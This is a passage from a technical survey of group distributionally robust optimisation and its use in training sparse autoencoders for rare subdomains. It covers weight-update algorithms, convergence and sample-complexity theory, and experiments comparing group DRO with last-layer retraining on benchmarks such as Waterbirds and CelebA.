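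Clustering can't solve the problem of outliers, but it makes them easier to inspect. Sohoni and colleagues gave some images the wrong class label and found that GEORGE still helped as long as each class had fewer mislabelled images than members of its smallest true group. Beyond that point, a cluster of errors looks much like a cluster of rare examples. But a person can check a few examples from each cluster, which is far less work than checking the whole dataset. A small set of examples known to be clean also helps, because it should contain hardly any examples from a cluster of errors.

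For an SAE, the natural candidates to cluster are the language model's activations, a separate embedding of the text, and the SAE's own code. The code seems the worst choice. If the dictionary has no atoms for a subdomain, the code may not distinguish that subdomain from other text, and the group that most needs protection won't form a cluster. The activations do distinguish any subdomains that differ in error, because the SAE's error depends only on the activation vector. Such subdomains must have different distributions of activations, although a clustering algorithm may still miss the difference.

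### Probabilistic membership

An example may belong to a group only in part, or we may be unsure which group it belongs to. Ghosal and Li replace the label with a probability $Q_{ig}$ that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and define the group's loss as

$$L_g=\frac{\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i Q_{ig}}.$$

They add the same kind of small-group adjustment as Sagawa and colleagues, using $\sum_i Q_{ig}$ as the group's size. They train a separate classifier on a small labelled set to obtain the probabilities.

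Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. Group DRO with a group label for every image reached 90.7% and 88.7%, but differences this small are within or close to the variation between runs. The saving in labels is more impressive, since the method still reached 89.2% and 89.4% with group labels for only 5% of the validation set and none of the training set.

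These benchmarks have only four groups, and the attribute to predict is fairly visible. Rare subdomains are less forgiving of errors in the probabilities. Suppose that a subdomain makes up 1% of the data and has a loss of 3, while everything else has a loss of 1. A classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to true members and 0.05 to everything else, which sounds accurate. But the common examples are so numerous that they supply most of the total probability, and the estimated group loss is

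$$\frac{0.01\times0.9\times3+0.99\times0.05\times1}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.05}\approx1.31.$$

The group hardly stands out any more. The probabilities average 5.9% when the group's share is 1%, a warning sign that can be checked before training if the share is roughly known. Sohoni and colleagues prove that, with the exact probabilities for each input, this kind of weighting gives an unbiased estimate of a group's loss, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

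### Uncertainty about the groups themselves

Even correct labels leave a further gap. The examples from a group are only a sample, and the group may change between training and use. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, therefore surround each group's observed distribution $\hat P_g$ with a ball of its own:

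$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\;\sum_g q_g\sup_{P:\,W(P,\hat P_g)\le\epsilon_g}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;x)\big].$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other. The balls described earlier contain only reweightings of the dataset's examples, while a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with new examples near the old ones.

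The inner worst case can rarely be computed exactly for a neural network. Konti and colleagues replace the limit on distance with a penalty, moving each training example $x$ to a nearby point $z$ that maximises $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(x,z)$, where $c(x,z)$ measures the size of the move and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each round of training moves the examples by gradient ascent, raises the weights of the groups with high loss, and then updates the model. The next section explains how the group weights are updated.

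For PCA, which minimises reconstruction error, this gives the same solution as ordinary group DRO when $c$ is squared distance and $\gamma>1$. The most damaging way to move an example is then along the part of it that the model fails to reconstruct, and each group's penalised loss is $\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}L_g$. The solution doesn't change because every group's loss rises by the same factor.

The extra layer changes the solution only if some groups are more uncertain than others. When each group has its own limit $\epsilon_g$ on the mean squared movement, the worst-case loss is

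$$\big(\sqrt{L_g}+\sqrt{\epsilon_g}\big)^2.$$

Two groups with the same error of 0.25 and limits of 0.01 and 0.09 would have worst-case losses of 0.36 and 0.64, so training would favour the second, more uncertain group. If small groups get larger limits, this works much like adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. Because an SAE's encoder is nonlinear, the moved examples could also reveal encoder failures on inputs close to the data. They are unlikely to represent a branch of the subdomain that lies far from every sampled example.

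## Solving the minimax problem

For a fixed model, comparing the group losses identifies the worst group, but the worst group can change as the model trains. One approach is to train at every step on the group with the highest current loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind was unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives every group a weight and changes the weights gradually.

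### Updating the group weights

The algorithm can start from equal weights, $q_g=1/m$. It then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is the step size for the weights.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
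5. Update the model by gradient descent on the weighted loss, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$.

The extra steps cost little. Sagawa and colleagues measured a running time within 5% of ordinary training.

Suppose that three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and that every round updates all three weights together.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
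| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Multiplier at step size 1 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 2.46 |
| Weight after one round | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Weight after five rounds, losses unchanged | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Weight after one round at step size 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.997 |

After each round, a group's weight is proportional to $\exp(\eta_q\times\text{its total loss so far})$. These are the weights of the tilted loss, with a tilt that grows during training. The weights settle only if the losses of the groups that share the weight become equal. If one group always has a higher loss because its lowest achievable loss is high, it eventually gets nearly all the weight.

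A large step size makes the weights slow to recover from an early imbalance. At step size 10, group 3 has 99.7% of the weight after one round. If the next update made all three losses equal, the weights would not change, because group 3's total loss would still exceed the others' by the same amount. Group 1 would match group 3's weight only after its loss had exceeded group 3's by 0.7 in total, and until then the model would train almost entirely on group 3. A step size that is too small makes the weights slow to respond to a persistent gap. Over 1,000 rounds, a constant gap of 0.6 between two groups' losses multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 400 at a step size of 0.01, but only by 1.8 at 0.001.

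Updating one group at a time adds noise. If the first draw comes from group 1, its weight rises to 0.38 and the other two fall to 0.31, although group 1 has the lowest loss. This noise evens out if the algorithm samples every group equally often, but not if it draws examples in their natural proportions. Suppose a common group makes up 99% of the data and has a loss of 0.2, while a rare group makes up 1% and has a loss of 0.9. At step size 1, the logarithm of the common group's weight then grows by an average of $0.99\times0.2=0.198$ per draw, and that of the rare group by 0.009. The weight moves to the common group, the opposite of what group DRO requires. Dividing each loss by its group's sampling probability, in both the weight update and the model update, corrects this.

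### A game between the model and the weights

Theorists describe the algorithm as a repeated game in which one player chooses the model to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses the group weights to raise it.

The PCA example from the first section shows that such a game can cycle. Keeping the first axis gives errors of 0.10 and 1.00 in the two domains, and keeping the third gives 1.00 and 0.40. Suppose we refit PCA fully to the current weights in every round. PCA keeps the first axis whenever domain 1 has more than 40% of the weight, and the third axis whenever it has less. Starting from equal weights with step size 1, it keeps the first axis, then the third, first, third and third, after which the weights are equal again and the cycle repeats. Each domain's error averages 0.64 over the cycle, which is the lowest worst-group error that any single direction can reach, but in every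 round one of the domains has an error of 1.00.

The weights swing further when the step size is larger. Once the cycle begins, domain 2's weight ranges from 59% to 62% at a step size of 0.1, from 50% to 77% at 1, and from 5% to more than 99.9% at 10.

The convergence guarantee applies to the average of the models over all rounds. Write $\phi(\theta,q)=\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$ for the weighted loss, and let $\bar\theta$ and $\bar q$ be the averages of the parameters and weights over $T$ rounds. If every group loss is convex in $\theta$, then

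$$\max_q\phi(\bar\theta,q)-\min_\theta\phi(\theta,\bar q)\;\le\;\frac1T\Big[\max_q\sum_t\phi(\theta_t,q)-\sum_t\phi(\theta_t,q_t)\Big]+\frac1T\Big[\sum_t\phi(\theta_t,q_t)-\min_\theta\sum_t\phi(\theta,q_t)\Big].$$

The first bracket measures how much higher the loss would have been with the best fixed weights in hindsight, and the second measures how much lower it would have been with the best fixed model. The literature calls both quantities "regret", which here is unrelated to a group's floor. The left side is at least as large as the gap between the averaged model's worst-group loss and the lowest possible worst-group loss. This requires convexity, which ensures that the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average of the models' losses.

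For suitable step sizes, each bracket grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected error of their algorithm is at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}},$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, gradients and losses. Four times as many steps halve this bound, while doubling the number of groups slightly more than doubles it.

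### The least favourable mix

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the group DRO solution also minimises the average loss over some mix of the groups, provided the losses are continuous and convex and the set of parameters is closed, bounded and convex. This mix is called least favourable because the lowest loss a model can achieve is highest on that mix. Group DRO can therefore be read as learning a data mix, and researchers have used it to choose mixes for training language models.

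In the PCA example, the least favourable mix is 40% domain 1 and 60% domain 2. The average covariance then has variances of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.36 along the three axes, so the best single direction leaves an error of 0.64. The first axis, the third axis and the blend of the two all reach this error, so training on this mix could still produce the first axis, which has an error of 1.00 in domain 2. When several models tie like this, the mix alone does not determine which one is robust.

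The learned weights can also be hard to interpret. If two groups are nearly identical, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the model, so sampling noise can determine how the weight is split between them. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a related classification method. It shows that standard confidence intervals for the fitted model can fail when the groups are very similar or when one group takes most of the weight, and it constructs intervals that remain valid in both cases.

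Without convexity, there may be no group weights for which minimising the weighted average loss also minimises the worst-group loss. Suppose only three dictionaries are possible, with losses on two groups of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But for any weights that sum to one, at least one of the first two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, while the third always has 0.6, so minimising the weighted loss never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that fixed weights cannot always replace group DRO.

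### How many examples the convex theory requires

Sample complexity is the number of examples an algorithm needs to bring the worst-group loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. The main results assume that the parameters lie in a convex set of size $D$ and that the loss is convex, lies between 0 and 1, and changes by at most $G$ per unit of movement in the parameters. They also assume that the algorithm can request a fresh example from any group at any time.

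Under these assumptions, as Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain, the best possible worst-case number is known up to logarithmic factors:

$$\frac{G^2D^2+m}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The number of groups adds to the difficulty of the learning problem rather than multiplying it. The bound for Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm is much larger, at $m^2(G^2D^2+\log m)/\epsilon^2$. With $m=20$ groups, $GD=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the two bounds are 210,000 and about 16 million, ignoring constants.

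The algorithm can sample from only some of the groups in each round. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) proves that about $m\log(m)/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough in total, for any fixed number per round from 1 to $m$. Drawing five examples per round instead of one would therefore require a fifth as many rounds. This is convenient when a batch has room for only some of the groups.

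Nguyen and colleagues show that fewer examples can be enough if only a few groups have high losses. Their condition, $(\lambda,\beta)$-sparsity, requires that for every possible model there is a set of at most $\beta$ groups whose losses all exceed those of the other groups by at least $\lambda$. "Sparsity" here describes the losses of the groups and has nothing to do with sparse codes. The algorithm first draws examples from every group to estimate which ones are in this set. It then samples only those, and the required number becomes roughly

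$$\frac{m\,n}{\lambda^2}+\frac{G^2D^2+\beta}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters. For small enough $\epsilon$ the second term dominates, so $\beta$ replaces $m$ in the part that matters. For a large model the first term is a serious obstacle. An SAE with 16,384 latents on 768-dimensional activations has about 25 million parameters, so with 20 groups and $\lambda=0.1$ the first term is about 50 billion. Nguyen and colleagues also give versions that avoid this term, under further conditions. Group DRO itself can also limit the benefit, since it tends to equalise the highest losses, and every group tied for the worst counts towards $\beta$.

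They tested one of these versions on census records of 48,842 people, divided into ten groups by race and sex, by predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their algorithm came within 0.00004 of the optimal worst-group loss in fewer than 400,000 draws, while a standard algorithm had trouble getting that close after nearly a million. More than 60% of the draws came from one group of 186 women, who made up 0.4% of the records. In a run of a million draws, each of their records would appear more than 3,000 times. The theory assumes that each draw is a new example, but the algorithm sampled repeatedly from a fixed list, so its guarantee covers only these 186 women and not the larger population they represent.

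*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) studies how to minimize the worst regret across groups when each group has a different, fixed number of examples. With the ordinary objective, the error falls at a rate that depends only on the size of the smallest group's sample, so extra examples in the larger groups are wasted. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) therefore multiplies each group's loss by a separate scale factor, which gives each group its own guarantee. One of its methods samples groups in proportion to their number of examples. This keeps small groups from running out early and avoids repeating examples, but it weakens the guarantee for small groups.

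The excess-risk paper also considers comparing each group's loss with that of a single reference model instead of with the lowest loss achievable for that group. For SAEs, this would require training one extra dictionary instead of one per group. The objective would no longer be regret, but it would still correct for some of the differences in difficulty between groups.

### What remains without convexity

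The loss of a sparse autoencoder isn't convex. Two dictionaries with the same two atoms in opposite order reconstruct every input equally well, but their average contains two copies of a blend of the atoms and may reconstruct badly. Without convexity, the guarantee for averaged parameters and the sample-complexity results above no longer hold, and a least favourable mix need not exist. The semidefinite relaxation described earlier restores convexity for PCA, but no comparable relaxation is available for a full SAE.

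If the codes $z$ stay fixed, the error $\|x-W_{\text{dec}}\,z-b_{\text{pre}}\|_2^2$ is convex in the decoder's parameters. One could therefore freeze the encoder and train only the decoder by group DRO with a convergence guarantee, as long as the atoms are allowed to be shorter than unit length. This could adjust existing atoms to reconstruct a rare subdomain better, but it couldn't make a latent respond to a topic that the encoder doesn't detect.

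For the full problem, *Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that alternating gradient steps on the model and the weights cannot guarantee an optimal solution without further assumptions. Most nonconvex theory instead guarantees an approximately stationary point, where no small change to the parameters reduces the loss at an appreciable rate.

Stationarity is a weak guarantee for an SAE. Suppose every latent is dead, so the SAE returns the same vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ for every input. Dead latents get no gradient, so if $b_{\text{pre}}$ is the best constant for the worst group, this useless SAE is an exact stationary point of the group DRO objective.

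Reaching such a point can still take many steps. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a standard result for weakly convex functions, which are functions that become convex when a large enough multiple of the squared parameters is added. The result guarantees finding a point close to a $\delta$-stationary one within a number of gradient evaluations proportional to $\delta^{-4}$, so halving $\delta$ multiplies this bound by 16.

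Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, prove results for a broader class of minimax problems that includes group DRO. Their algorithm finds a model and weights that are each nearly stationary when the other is held fixed. To reduce noise, it occasionally computes a gradient over the whole training set and frequently corrects it using small batches. The group DRO objective is linear in the weights, so it satisfies their condition on the inner problem. For a smooth loss and $N$ training examples, the number of sampled gradients is then proportional to $\sqrt N\,\epsilon^{-4}$.

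Common SAEs do not meet the assumptions of these theorems on a finite training set. For a single latent, a loss such as $(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(w))^2$ is flat when $w$ is negative, and its slope changes abruptly to $-2$ when $w$ becomes positive. Adding a multiple of $w^2$ cannot make this corner convex. TopK and JumpReLU are worse because the reconstruction itself jumps when a latent switches on or off.

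Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) give a stronger result for a single neuron in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*. They argue that reaching a stationary point does not show that a neuron has learned anything useful, even with one group. Their model $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ predicts a numerical label $y$, where $\sigma$ is a known function such as ReLU. Their algorithm finds a $\hat w$ whose squared distance from the best robust choice is at most a constant times that choice's worst-group loss, plus $\epsilon$. It needs about $md/\epsilon^2$ examples for inputs with $d$ dimensions, and it tolerates arbitrary errors in $y$.

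The guarantee requires that extreme inputs are rare and that, in every group, the inputs that activate the neuron vary in all directions. A rare subdomain whose activations lie in a few directions would violate the second condition. An SAE is also harder to train than a single neuron, since it has thousands of interacting latents and isn't given the correct activations. So far, the evidence that group DRO can train large nonconvex models is experimental.

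### Large networks that fit every group

The best-known experiments, by Sagawa and colleagues in 2019, used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In all three datasets, a misleading attribute usually goes with the correct answer. The smallest group in CelebA has 1,387 of 162,770 images. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often signal a contradiction, and the smallest group has 1,521 pairs in which the first sentence implies the second although the second contains such a word.

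They trained ResNet50, an image network, and BERT, an early language model. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Objective | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | Average loss | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard, to convergence | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | Average loss | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
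| Strong penalty on large weights | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Standard training left almost no training loss for group DRO to redistribute, and group DRO made little difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. It helped on Waterbirds, but regularisation added a further 8 to 9 points there.

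The strong regularisation penalty, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, prevented the networks from fitting every example. The objective then determined which examples they got wrong. On Waterbirds, average-loss training reached 35.7% accuracy on the worst group's training images, while group DRO reached 97.5%. Stopping early, after one pass over the image data instead of 50 or 300, worked in a similar way. A stronger penalty did not help BERT, so regularisation has to suit the model.

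Sampling every group equally often, without adaptive weights, achieved much of the gain on the image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues compared this method with average loss and group DRO, tuning all three over a wider range of settings. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for average loss, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% for average loss, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling does not account for how hard each group is, and on MultiNLI it seems to have overemphasised a rare group at the expense of others.

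Group DRO did not need exactly the right groups. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the correct groups.

### Adjusting for the size of a group

Regularisation reduced overfitting but did not make it equal across groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. The adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ from the previous section is a rough estimate of the gap between training and test loss for a group with $n_g$ examples.

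The added term is constant, so it has no gradient and affects training only through the group weights. If two groups tie for the highest adjusted loss, the smaller one has the lower training loss.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where overfitting varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Too large a $C$ improves performance on the small groups at the expense of the large ones, as happened on Waterbirds at $C=4$.

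Sagawa and colleagues chose $C$ by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and they could build a Waterbirds validation set with many more examples of the rare combinations than a random split would contain. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) analyses a procedure that trains by group DRO on one set and tunes the method on another, and finds that the scarcest group limits the guarantees at both stages. This is partly because replacing one example can change a group's mean loss by up to $2M/n_g$, where $M$ bounds the size of a single loss. For $M=1$, this maximum is 0.036 in a group of 56 and 0.0006 in a group of 3,500.

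### Repeating a small subdomain

Unlike these classifiers, an SAE trained on a large corpus usually leaves enough training error for group DRO to work without extra regularisation. But it can still overfit a small group if training repeats the group's examples often enough. Suppose a subdomain has 10,000 tokens and training processes 100 million. If the subdomain's weight is 50% and training samples groups by weight, each of its tokens appears about 5,000 times. Weighting the loss instead of repeating the tokens doesn't avoid the problem, because the same 10,000 tokens still determine half of the objective.

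If training repeats a rare subdomain's passages often, the SAE may memorise them by devoting atoms to particular passages. The subdomain's training loss then falls, so group DRO shifts weight from it to other groups, even though the SAE may reconstruct new text from the subdomain no better than before. Computing the weights from held-out losses would reveal this failure but could also make it worse. The held-out loss would stay high or even rise as the SAE memorised the training passages, so the subdomain would get more weight and more repetition. It is safer to use held-out losses to decide when to stop training or which saved version of the SAE to keep.

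Limiting repetition addresses the cause more directly. If the subdomain's tokens should each appear at most $R$ times on average, its share of the samples must not exceed $Rn_g/N$, where $N$ is now the total number of tokens processed. With $R=20$, the limit in this example is 0.2%, which is far below 50% but still 20 times the subdomain's share if its tokens appeared once each. The best value of $R$ for an SAE must be found by experiment, and probably depends on the number of latents and on L0.

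The constant $C$ in the adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ has the same units as the loss, so a value that suits a classifier may be negligible for squared errors in the hundreds. The count $n_g$ should reflect the number of independent examples. A million tokens from 100 documents are much less informative than a million tokens from 100,000 documents, so the number of documents is usually safer to use than the number of tokens. The adjustment also increases the weight on small groups, and hence how often their data is repeated, so it works best with a limit on repeats. One can check for memorisation directly by testing whether the latents that a rare subdomain gained also fire on held-out documents from that subdomain.

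## Deciding whether to retrain the underlying network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can only decompose what the network represents. If a language model gives passages about two related drugs the same activation vector, no dictionary can separate them, whatever loss or group weights are used to train it. So before training an SAE for the worst-off group, it is worth finding out whether the rare subdomain is missing from the activations or only from the dictionary.

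Retraining the network also changes what the SAE describes. If the aim is to monitor a particular model, and that model doesn't represent some distinction, the SAE should have no latent for it. Retraining makes sense mainly when the aim is also to improve the model's own handling of the subdomain.

### Probing the activations and the code

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts a label from a network's internal state. To locate the failure, researchers can train one probe on the raw activations and another on the SAE's codes for the same passages, then compare them on held-out passages.

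| Probe on activations | Probe on codes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The dictionary keeps the distinction, perhaps spread over several latents |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The dictionary loses it |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The network doesn't represent it at this layer, or the probes are too weak |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The activations contain it in a form that a linear probe can't read |

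The last row is possible because the encoder is nonlinear, even though the SAE computes the code from the activations and can't add information. Suppose one feature pushes a coordinate up and another pushes it down. No single threshold on that coordinate detects whether either feature is present, but a linear probe on the code can add up the two latents that represent them.

The labels should mark distinctions within the subdomain, such as which of two drugs a passage discusses, because a dictionary can identify a topic without distinguishing anything inside it. If a probe on raw activations fails, the network may still represent the distinction. With 50 labelled passages and thousands of coordinates, the probe may have overfitted, and the distinction may be clearer at another layer. Adding labels, using a nonlinear probe and testing a few other layers all take much less effort than retraining,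 so they should come first.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide a good template in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and probed Google's Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each prompt. For the SAE probes, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression on them. For the raw activations, they used five methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved test performance when the best method was chosen on validation data.

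The SAE probes did not help. With plenty of balanced data, they were selected on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and found no meaningful gain at any setting. The imbalance experiment does not measure coverage of rare text, because it changed how often a concept appeared in the probe's training data but left the SAE's training data unchanged.

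Raw activations usually score at least as well as codes, so a small deficit for the codes is normal even on common text. The useful measure is how much larger the deficit is on the rare subdomain. Suppose AUROC is 0.97 on activations and 0.95 on codes for a common subdomain, and 0.95 and 0.70 for a rare one. The deficits are 0.02 and 0.25, which suggests that the dictionary is the problem. If the rare subdomain scored 0.70 on both activations and codes, a new SAE on the same layer would probably not help.

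The same weakness can appear in both a vision model's features and the codes of an SAE trained on them. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports probes that sort images into 100 classes, using features from three image models and codes from SAEs trained on those features. Every probe exceeded 90% accuracy for BLIP, as did 18 of 19 for DINOv3. For CLIP, accuracy was lower on both the raw features and the SAE codes, so better dictionaries alone seem unlikely to close the gap.

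What a probe measures depends on how many latents it can use. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests SAEs on GPT-2 with probes that use either the single best latent or the best 50. A single-latent probe tests whether the dictionary has something close to a dedicated latent, which a person monitoring a topic would want. A 50-latent probe can succeed by combining general latents. Neither kind of probe shows that the network uses the information it contains.

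### Retraining only the last layer

If the activations don't represent the subdomain, the obvious remedy is to retrain the network with group DRO. Researchers disagree about whether this improves the network's features, and nearly all the evidence comes from classifiers trained on data with misleading cues, such as the water behind a waterbird. In these classifiers, a feature extractor turns the input into a vector, and a last layer takes a weighted sum of that vector for each class. If a classifier fails on waterbirds over land, the extractor may never have learned the shape of the bird, or the last layer may ignore shape and rely on the background.

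Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two possibilities. They trained a network on average loss, froze the feature extractor and threw away the last layer. They then fitted a new last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set containing all the examples from the smallest group and an equal number drawn from each of the others. They repeated the fit ten times with different draws and averaged the weights. An L1 penalty let the new layer drop irrelevant features. They call the method deep feature reweighting (DFR).

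| Worst-group accuracy | Average loss | Average loss, then DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

DFR used group labels only for the validation data, while group DRO also needed them for the whole training set. DFR had lower average accuracy than ordinary training (94.2% versus 98.1% on Waterbirds, for example).

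In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on photographs of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it reached 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but gave the background too much weight.

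These networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so a further experiment used smaller ones trained from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the object to classify. When the digit always matched the class, the networks relied on it completely and got every mismatched image in the worst group wrong. A new classifier on the frozen features could still classify the bottom half when it showed a harder pair of digits or an item of clothing. It only partly succeeded with cars and trucks, because the easy cue had kept the network from learning the difficult feature well, and reweighting could not supply it. When the digit matched in 99% of training images instead of all of them, the new classifier could identify even the cars and trucks with high accuracy.

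### Does group DRO learn better features?

DFR's results show that average-loss training learns good features, but group DRO could still learn better ones. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tests this by applying DFR's last-layer retraining to networks trained with each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 68.8% for average-loss training and 90.6% for group DRO. After retraining, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90%, respectively, so group DRO's advantage had disappeared.

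They repeated the comparison on six image and text datasets, one of which, a set of chest X-rays, lacked the training labels that group DRO needs. They also tried methods that weight groups or classes by their size. After last-layer retraining, none of these methods beat average-loss training by more than one or two points on any dataset. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO models either, except on satellite images, where the validation data were more recent than the training data. Group DRO had apparently learned a nearly optimal last layer, but its features were little better for the task than those from average-loss training.

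The strong regularisation that Sagawa and colleagues needed seems to work the same way. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues found that training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it.

The choice of pretrained model had a much larger effect. A ResNet50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a new last layer. Training the feature extractor on Waterbirds as well raised this to 92.9%. For a larger model pretrained on more images, the same training raised accuracy from 94% to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor benchmark for feature learning, because pretrained models already have most of the features it requires. It is also weaker evidence about group DRO, since an objective can hardly improve features that are already close to sufficient.

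### Limits and later tests

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert studied a harder case, skin-lesion images in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. They created the group missing from training by pasting patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets, then retrained the last layer on balanced validation data.

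| Test group | Average loss | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Accuracy on the original worst group rose by 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 17, making them the new worst group. Le and colleagues also used heat maps to see which parts of an image activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded to the lesion and some to the patch. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and the retrained layer still used such neurons.

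A last layer can sometimes undo mixing. If one neuron outputs $c+s$, where $c$ is the lesion signal and $s$ the patch signal, and another outputs $s$, subtracting the second from the first recovers $c$. But a neuron that switches from the lesion to the patch when a patch is present outputs something like $(1-s)\,c+s$. With a patch present, $s=1$ and the output is 1 whatever the lesion looks like, so no weight on that neuron can recover $c$. Other neurons may still carry the lesion signal, and a few heat maps can't establish whether they do. Le and colleagues also warn that the maps may be inaccurate and that their results may not carry over to other datasets.

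The mixing may also happen late in the network. Many image networks average their features over all positions just before the last layer. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) argues that this averaging entangles the object with its surroundings, and replaces it with a learned weighting of positions. The learned weighting did better than DFR on all the datasets in the comparison. An SAE on an earlier layer might therefore find a distinction that an SAE on the final vector cannot.

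More recent comparisons show no clear winner between the two methods. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2025) compared many methods on eight datasets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 57.6% for average loss, 66.2% for DFR and 67.4% for group DRO, but the differences were much larger on some datasets. DFR led on Waterbirds (91.0% to 78.6%), while group DRO led on MultiNLI (76.0% to 68.5%) and on NICO++ (37.8% to 23.7%), a set of objects photographed in different contexts. Jeong and colleagues didn't retrain the last layer of the group DRO models, so we can't tell whether better features explain group DRO's lead on MultiNLI and NICO++.

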